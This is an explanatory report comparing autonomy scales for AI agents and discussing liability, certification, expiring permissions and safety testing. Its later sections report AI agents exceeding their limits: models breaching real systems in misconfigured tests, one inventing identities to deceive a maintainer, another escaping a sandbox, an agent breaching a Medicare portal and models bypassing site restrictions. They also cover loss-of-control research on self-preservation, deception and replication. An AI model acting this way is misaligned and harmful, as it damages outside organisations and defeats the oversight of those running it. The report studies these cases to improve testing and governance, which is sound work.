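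Applying the levels for cars to other machines makes matters worse, because an agent at level A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale still needs its principal for critical decisions. If a legislator copied the rule for cars and moved responsibility away from users at A.3, users would not be responsible for decisions they were still supposed to make.

### Rating one action at a time

Medicine has produced several scales of its own. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels, from giving information (A0) and advice (A1) to managing care adaptively (A4). The two most important boundaries are at A2, where the system prepares an action, such as a prescription, that a clinician must approve before it is carried out, and at A3, where the system acts within set limits without approval for each case.

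Liu and Liu rate a task and an action within a particular workflow, not a product. One hospital assistant could be A1 when it suggests a diagnosis, A2 when it drafts a new prescription and A3 when it sends appointment reminders. A single rating for the assistant would be too low for the reminders or too high for the diagnoses. Rating by task and action solves much of the problem with rating a product such as Claude Code, whose autonomy also varies with the job and the settings. However, a hospital would need to keep many more ratings.

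Proposals in medicine also divide systems into parts. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* divides a workflow into tasks, such as summarising notes or reviewing medicines, and calls for closer review when harm could be severe or irreversible. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* reports separately on what a clinical robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without input, and which person remains accountable. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* assesses each function separately, then rates the whole system at the highest level at which any function may act. This rule is cautious, but a harmless booking function that acts without approval could raise the rating of a system whose diagnoses always need it.

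For machines that touch patients, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) adds a limit based on what happens when they fail. A robot that turns patients in bed must first show competence. Its permitted actions then depend on whether staff can notice a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and on how bad the consequences could be. So a robot that turns patients well nearly every time might still not be allowed to do so alone. The same reasoning supports the one-day delay on insurance payments, which makes mistakes recoverable without making the agent more competent.

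These scales reuse the same numbers for different things:

| Scale | What level 3 means |
|---|---|
| SAE | The car drives under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The agent does most tasks but needs its principal for critical decisions. |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent does the work and consults its user. |
| Liu and Liu | The system acts within limits without approval for each case. |
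| Dental framework | The system carries out an action after a clinician starts it. |

Liu and Liu's A3 and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 clash the most, even though the labels look almost identical. A hospital that bought an "A3" system could expect it to ask about every critical decision and find that it asked about none. For a vocabulary to be shared, a contract or law has to name the scale and describe the level in words.

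### What counts as review?

Utah's AI policy office published a draft law on November 24 that divides clinical AI into three classes without using numbers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts before a provider reviews the action, but it must follow a written, approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose, treat or prescribe without any "meaningful review".

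Much depends on "meaningful review", so the draft defines it. A provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches the patient, and must have authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

- spot checks that cover only some of the outputs;
- a review that takes place once the patient has already received the output;
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete;
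- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing;
- a review by a clinician who has too heavy a workload, or who lacks the time or information to judge each case.

The last item addresses a weakness in every scale based on approvals. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its permission prompts, so a system can require approval for each action and still receive little scrutiny. Under the Utah draft, a hospital could not put a system in the assistive class just by adding an approval button. But someone would have to judge how much time is too little, and a hospital and an injured patient are likely to disagree.

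Systems in the other two classes could operate only under temporary agreements with the state, which include regular audits. By contrast, a discussion draft from Senator Cassidy would have Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, test paying for AI that performs clinical functions on its own.

### Who pays for the damage?

Soder and colleagues propose five autonomy levels to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. They take from British car laws the principle that responsibility should move to the companies that build the agent as users lose control. They group the makers of the model, the scaffold and the rest of the system as developers, because a victim can't easily find out which of them made the mistake.

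Under negligence, the usual rule, someone pays for harm if they failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay even if they were careful, as the owner of a chemical plant might after an explosion. Soder and colleagues think strict liability is unlikely to suit Levels 1 to 3. They think it may suit Level 5, where agents have very open-ended access and little oversight, and Level 4 if its built-in checks are weak.

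Besides autonomy, the levels depend on how many functions an agent has and which outside tools it can use, criteria that are closer to generality and efficacy. An unsupervised agent with one narrow task is therefore hard to place. It is also unclear who is responsible at Level 3. In the brief's summary, responsibility begins to shift to developers at Levels 3 and 4, but in its main text, it stays with users up to Level 3. The brief places agents that need a user's approval for financial transactions at Level 3 or 4, so this difference could determine who pays in the case of the insurance agent before its promotion.

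A simple rule of "less control, less liability" would also reward carelessness, because the insurer could give its agent more freedom and then blame the developer for the results. Soder and colleagues recognise this and want users to remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and supervising it. They were also concerned that nobody could yet tell whether the 2024 Act's incentives worked, because no cars covered by the Act were in use on British roads when they wrote.

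The Utah draft deals with the same risk by making several parties liable. For systems that act before a clinician reviews the action, it treats whoever controls the system as a health care provider whom a patient can sue for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone with the "authority or practical ability" to deploy, configure or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any of them. The draft gives more protection to a clinician who acts on a wrong output, presuming that the clinician met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error.

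### Does describing an AI as autonomous shift blame?

Juries decide many of these cases, and their intuitions may not match the legal scheme. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested this in five online experiments with British and American participants, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They used Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent, varied autonomy, and kept efficacy, goal complexity and generality constant.

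In each story, people lose money after someone or something hacks their bank accounts. One experiment divided about 160 people into three groups. In the low-agency version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the medium version, the user only tells it to make money, and it chooses hacking. In the high version, the AI chooses both the goal and the method, because it wants more influence over society. Participants scored the AI and the user separately from 0 to 100:

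| AI agency | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

From the low to the medium version, blame for the user fell by 37 points and blame for the AI rose by 26. Letting the AI choose its goal as well made no significant difference to how much people saw it as the cause. People seem to have treated the three versions as two cases, which fits poorly with a law that shifts liability gradually over five levels.

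However, the experiment doesn't isolate autonomy. The user orders a crime in the first story and makes an innocent request in the second, so part of the change reflects the user's wrongdoing. In another experiment, which swapped the roles, an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed. Participants blamed the person more than the AI (about 87 compared with 57). They therefore blamed the human more whether the human ordered the crime or carried it out.

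Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause. They gave the user lower scores than before, particularly when the user had made an innocent request, but their view of the AI hardly changed.

In the last experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts: a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. In the medium version, the user's score as a cause fell from 51 to 25 and their blame score fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing in both descriptions. The scores come from participants in separate experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But the result suggests that a lawyer could help a user's case just by explaining the scaffold.

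The participants could blame the AI as much as they liked, but a court can't make an AI pay. Jurors who think the AI is mostly at fault would still have to decide which person or company should compensate the victim, and the experiments did not cover that decision.

Nonalgorithmic describes a malpractice study that comes closer to a jury's decision. The study gave 652 adults a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. When people also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the figure fell to 48.8%. An agentic profile contains no error rate, so a court that relied on the profile alone would lack a fact that strongly influenced these judgments.

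### Certificates and understated ratings

If a higher rating brings more duties, developers have a reason to argue for a lower one. In December 2016, Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, on the grounds that a person still had to monitor them. California revoked the registrations of 16 cars.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. This body could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company. The process would have four steps:

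1. The developer provides a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is a set of evidence that the agent will not exceed a certain level.
2. The certifying body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate. If not, the developer has to change the agent or the evidence.
4. The developer stores the certificate with the agent's data, where other developers and agents can read it.

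The last step would help people who combine agents from different companies. A group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, and a group of L5 agents might be hard to steer or audit.

Private tests make it harder to exaggerate, but a developer could still get a low rating in Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation by submitting an agent that performs badly. The evaluation gives L5 to an agent that succeeds alone and a lower level to one that needs help. For a legal limit, it would be safer to give the agent its most permissive settings and see whether it can act without approval. The insurance agent would then count as able to pay by itself if any setting allowed it, however often it asked for help.

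Testing also requires staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that in August the EU gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models, with an evaluation unit of 36 people. A unit of that size may be able to examine a few leading models, but it could not check every insurer that connects one of them to a bank account, even though autonomy and efficacy depend on those connections.

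Liability can deter companies from some understatement of their systems' ratings, even if nobody checks the ratings in advance. Under the Utah draft's wording, a company with the practical ability to configure or disable a system could be liable whatever rating it had claimed. This helps only after someone has been harmed and can show what the system could do, so regulators would still want companies to keep records of permissions and actions.

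### Permissions that expire

A correct rating can become wrong when an agent gets a new tool. Liu and colleagues call for a new assessment after any change in capabilities, tools or context, but this relies on someone noticing the change. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) offers security teams a simple safeguard, a table that lists each workflow with the agent's level of autonomy, the person who answers for it and the date its authority expires.

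If the agent's authority has an expiry date, it lapses when everyone forgets to review it. The insurer could let the agent pay small claims for six months, then return the work to handlers unless a named manager renewed the permission. But a change made the next day, such as raising the payment limit from $2,000 to $20,000, could go unreviewed until the permission expired, so the insurer would need both rules. Liu and Liu likewise propose withdrawing or reducing a system's authority when the conditions that justified it no longer hold.

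### Can a law depend on a level?

Assessors may disagree about which level a borderline agent belongs to. Suppose two assessors each have an 80% chance of putting such an agent on the correct side of the line between A.3 and A.4, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 32% of these agents, and a company could look for the more lenient assessor. Liu and Liu leave it to independent studies to test whether people using their scale agree, and the dental framework describes its checklist as preliminary.

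More detail does not necessarily solve the problem. The TrustX framework from Liu and colleagues scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, memory and data sensitivity. It calculates an average, but any single score of 3 makes an agent high-risk, and an agent whose highest score is 2 is always at least medium-risk, so the average never changes the result. Letting one score of 3 decide the tier keeps a serious danger from being hidden by low scores, as intended, but it also makes the top tier very large. If each dimension had an independent 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents would be high-risk.

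The insurance agent could be in that tier before it can pay anyone, because it handles customers' regulated personal data. Full authority to make transactions would also put it there, so giving it that authority would not change its tier. Its agentic profile would change, at least in autonomy, though people could disagree about the exact level.

A legislator can avoid much of that argument by basing duties on facts that people can check. A rule might apply to any agent that can make a payment of more than $1,000 without a person approving it. Two inspectors should nearly always agree on whether the insurance agent meets this condition, even if one rates it A.3 and the other A.4. The dimensions would still help the legislator decide which facts belong in the rule and notice what it leaves out, such as how many payments the agent can make in a day.

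The Utah draft combines the two approaches. A hospital would have to record the class of each AI tool, along with which version is running, which patients it serves, who may act on its output, who hears about failures and who is legally responsible. If a hospital and a regulator disagreed about the class, they could both refer to these details.

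## What do the dimensions add to safety testing?

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but many of the agents that will run on it do not exist yet. A customer may later connect the model to a payment system, give it a memory or stop asking a person to approve its actions. Any of these changes can alter the agent's profile, so a test result applies only to a model in a particular set-up. The four dimensions help testers describe that set-up and notice when a result no longer applies.

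### One model in a permit office

Suppose a city council tests an agent on old applications for parking permits. The agent recommends a decision on each one and is wrong 2% of the time. A clerk who reviews the recommendations and catches nine errors in ten would cut the error rate to 0.2%. If the council handles 500 applications a week, about one resident a week would then get a wrong decision. If the council instead lets the agent decide by itself, about ten residents a week would get a wrong decision, although the model hasn't changed.

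If the council gives the agent a memory, a false statement by one applicant could influence later decisions. The original test could not have revealed this problem because the agent started afresh with each old application. To find it, a tester would have to run applications in sequence and plant a false statement early on.

For each dimension, a tester can vary the set-up and record what happens:

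| Dimension | What to vary | What to record | A conclusion that may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Approval of every decision, of refusals only, or of none | Who approves, how many errors they catch, how quickly they can stop the agent | "Residents rarely get a wrong decision" |
| Efficacy | Read-only access, write access to a copy, write access to the live database, internet access | Every system the agent can actually reach, and which changes staff can undo | "Its mistakes do no damage" |
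| Goal complexity | Length of the task, number of dependent steps, limits such as a budget | Success at each length, and which limits the agent breaks | "It follows the rules" |
| Generality | Types of request and languages, including some outside the intended use | Results for each type separately | "It turns down improper requests" |

The third row matters because longer tasks give rare faults more chances to occur. If an agent breaks a rule in one step in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will break a rule at least once in about 1% of ten-step tasks and 39% of 500-step tasks. A council that tested an agent only on single applications would therefore learn little about how it would behave when reorganising a whole parking scheme.

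Changing one setting at a time shows which change caused a fault, but it can miss faults that occur only when two settings change together. For example, an agent may be safe with write access if a clerk approves each decision, or without approval if it only drafts letters. With write access and no approval step, it can cancel valid permits before anyone notices.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Three approval settings, four kinds of access, three task lengths and five types of request make 180 combinations. As with the insurer's payments, ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure for each combination, or about 54,000 in total. The council would do better to start with the settings it plans to use, then test the riskier ones that staff could switch on without asking anyone.

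### What the companies' thresholds measure

The leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for models rather than for deployed agents. Each company promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities. One of these is doing AI research, since a model that could do it well might speed up the development of even more powerful models. The companies revise their frameworks from time to time. In the 2025 versions, the thresholds for AI research were roughly these:

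| Framework | Less demanding threshold | More demanding threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Dramatically accelerate the growth of the effective computing power used to train models |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Match a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
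| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

These thresholds mainly concern goal complexity, because research involves long projects whose steps depend on one another. They also require some generality, though only within AI research. "Automate" here refers to what a model could do without help, not to its autonomy, so a model would meet the threshold even if a person had to approve each of its experiments.

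The thresholds about the speed of progress are closest to efficacy because they concern effects on the world. But a model can have those effects only if a company gives it computers and uses its results.

Rating the model has advantages, because a developer can't foresee every customer's set-up and someone who stole the model could remove any approval step. But a threshold based on the ability to do AI research is a poor guide to which deployments are dangerous, because an agent doesn't need to match a research team to break into a badly protected server.

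### What the agents could actually reach

In several incidents in 2026, agents reached systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

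A profile based on the test's documentation would have repeated the mistake of describing the agents' environment as simulated. The profile could have helped only if someone had also checked for an internet connection, for example by trying to reach an outside address before the test began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar check that now runs during tests. If a model unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

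Finding such cases afterwards took a great deal of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute intentionally gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses. The Institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. During this test, it invented identities to win over a software maintainer. A profile would have shown the open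 connection in advance. The Institute's cybersecurity tests no longer include internet access as standard.

Even a correctly configured simulation may not contain a capable agent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape from an isolated test environment and break into Hugging Face. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about this kind of escape, but their efficacy matrix takes the environment as given. If an agent is good at hacking, the environment it can act on depends partly on its skill, so putting a better model in the same sandbox could raise the agent's efficacy even without new tools.

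According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), an OpenAI agent was researching the cost of public healthcare when it breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal on June 18 and reached both public and non-public files. The portal offers statistics to anyone, but the agent found a way to make the server run instructions without an account or password.

OpenAI and the prime minister disagree about what happened next. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. The prime minister said the agent also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both said there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

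An agent that can send requests to outside servers can do whatever the most poorly protected server it can reach allows. Its efficacy rating should depend on where it can send requests, as well as on what its tools are for. A rater who saw only a tool for fetching web pages would probably have given this agent a low efficacy rating.

A high autonomy rating could also have led someone to monitor the work as it happened. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity only in mid-August, during a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident, and told the Australian government on September 10.

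Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For instance, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions to get data that required a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the cybersecurity incidents.

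Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. This lowered the agents' efficacy without changing the model. It protects outsiders during tests, but it doesn't affect what the model would do if a customer gave it web access. Tests on copies of websites may also provide weaker evidence of that behaviour.

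A profile drawn up beforehand would have flagged the UK test and the work on live websites, at least for combining high autonomy with access to outsiders. It would have missed the misconfigured tests unless someone had checked the connection, and the Hugging Face breach unless the rater had doubted that the sandbox was secure.

The warning would also have applied to many harmless runs. Fortune reports that Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs where Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 47,000. Profiles are therefore more useful for choosing which runs to monitor closely than for predicting which will go wrong.

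### Can a council rely on existing benchmarks?

The council could do less testing itself if existing benchmarks covered its needs. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, looked for benchmarks that a government office could use. They describe agents by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions but take their criteria for benchmarks from research on public administration. They say a benchmark's tasks should be realistic, specific to the public sector, and dependent on one another, as in a real process. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and whether it treats different groups of people fairly.

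The researchers collected 1,312 papers through a keyword search and had a language model label them. Two researchers also labelled each of 54 papers to refine and check the model's instructions. No benchmark met all the criteria, and only eight combined dependent tasks with work specific to the public sector. Of the papers, 20.7% reported costs, 1.9% reported fairness, and 77.6% reported neither.

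The language model was unreliable on one criterion, dependent tasks, which it found in 27.3% of papers, compared with 8.8% for the human labellers. Its agreement with them (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.29. This error makes the main finding safer, because no benchmark qualified even with the extra positive labels. However, the model labelled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the humans did (15.2% compared with 23.5%), so it may have missed some useful benchmarks. Few of those could have met every criterion, since so few papers report fairness.

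An agentic profile also omits cost and fairness. The permit agent would have the same four ratings whether it treated all residents alike or wrongly refused disabled applicants twice as often as others. A council would need to test fairness separately, with enough applications from each group to detect a difference.

### How good is the evidence on loss of control?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) review 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, in which developers become unable to predict or steer an AI system. One property is agency, which they divide into Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions. Others include self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running.

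Some studies covered more than one property, which made 25 assessments in all. In each, three of the researchers answered three questions:

- Did the study measure the property it claimed to measure (construct validity)?
- Did it cover all the important aspects of that property (content validity)?
- Would its findings hold in real use (external validity)?

Each study was scored "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" by majority, and none got "reasonable" for external validity. Uuk and colleagues judged six of the eight properties, including agency, "weakly plausible". They called autonomous replication "speculative" because two studies had conflicting results, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. The evidence comes from models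 released by mid-2025, so it can't show what current models are unable to do.

The evidence on agency covers the four dimensions unevenly. Two of the three studies are METR's work on time horizons, which is most informative about goal complexity. It provides little evidence about efficacy, since an agent can finish a long programming task in a sandbox without affecting anyone. Uuk and colleagues also warn that success at programming doesn't show that an agent could manage dangerous work in other fields.

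The raters often gave the same score, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. All three agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. However, almost 79% of all their ratings were "caution". Raters who chose at random in the same proportions would agree about 64% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the raters closed:

Kappa = (0.729 − 0.642) / (1 − 0.642) = 0.24

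Uuk and colleagues call this fair agreement. They argue that the skewed scores make kappa too low, and they also report a Gwet's AC1 of 0.67. Under this statistic, which is designed for such cases, chance agreement is only about 18%. The disagreements were mostly small, and one rater chose "reasonable" while another chose "insufficient" in only two of the 75 cases.

The higher figure doesn't show that the raters could tell stronger studies from weaker ones, because raters who gave nearly every study the middle score would also get a high AC1. The raters may not have been fully independent either, since they could see the same AI-generated comments.

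Small disagreements between raters can change the conclusions. When Uuk and colleagues considered how other raters might have scored the studies, agency fell to "speculative" with a stricter rater and rose to "highly plausible" with a more generous one. A regulator who used only the middle verdict would miss how much it depends on the rater.

Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible test of the most dangerous properties could have high external validity. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a model onto the internet to see whether it can copy itself between servers. The researchers recommend more realistic test environments, independent testers and incident reports from agents already in use. Incident reports also have limits, because the worst failures might be impossible to detect or undo.

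### What the agent would do with its abilities

A profile records what an agent can do and how closely people supervise it, but not its propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance. Uuk and colleagues focused on capabilities partly because they found little literature on propensities.

The misconfigured cybersecurity tests show why propensity needs its own tests. Anthropic reports that the models had internet access they were not supposed to have, and that they tried to stop the task in some cases and carried on in others. The efficacy rating would have been much the same in both cases, so it would not distinguish between them.

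One explanation is that the models thought they were in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Other testers could use the same method, keeping an agent's tools and permissions fixed while changing the evidence it has about its situation.

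An agent with a harmless aim can still take harmful actions, so checking that its aims are benign is not enough. In the misconfigured tests, Anthropic found that the models tried only to solve the exercises they had been given and did not try to hide their actions. But they had too little regard for the people whose systems they entered.

On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a different problem, in which a model acts against the user's instructions because of a motivation of its own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. The blog's case studies are meant to turn this concern into specific acts that testers can count, such as altering a record or hiding a code change.

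A count of such acts should be reported with a profile of the agent. In the UK test, they occurred in nine of 43 runs (21%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. That rate applies to one model on a hacking task with an open connection and its safeguards off. The model's rate in a permit office may differ, but it isn't necessarily zero.

The council could measure the rate itself. A tester could set the agent a deadline it can't meet honestly and give it write access to a copy of the database, where it could backdate late applications. The tester could run this several hundred times with a clerk approving the agent's actions and several hundred times without. The results would show how often the agent changes the dates, and whether it does so more often when nobody is checking.
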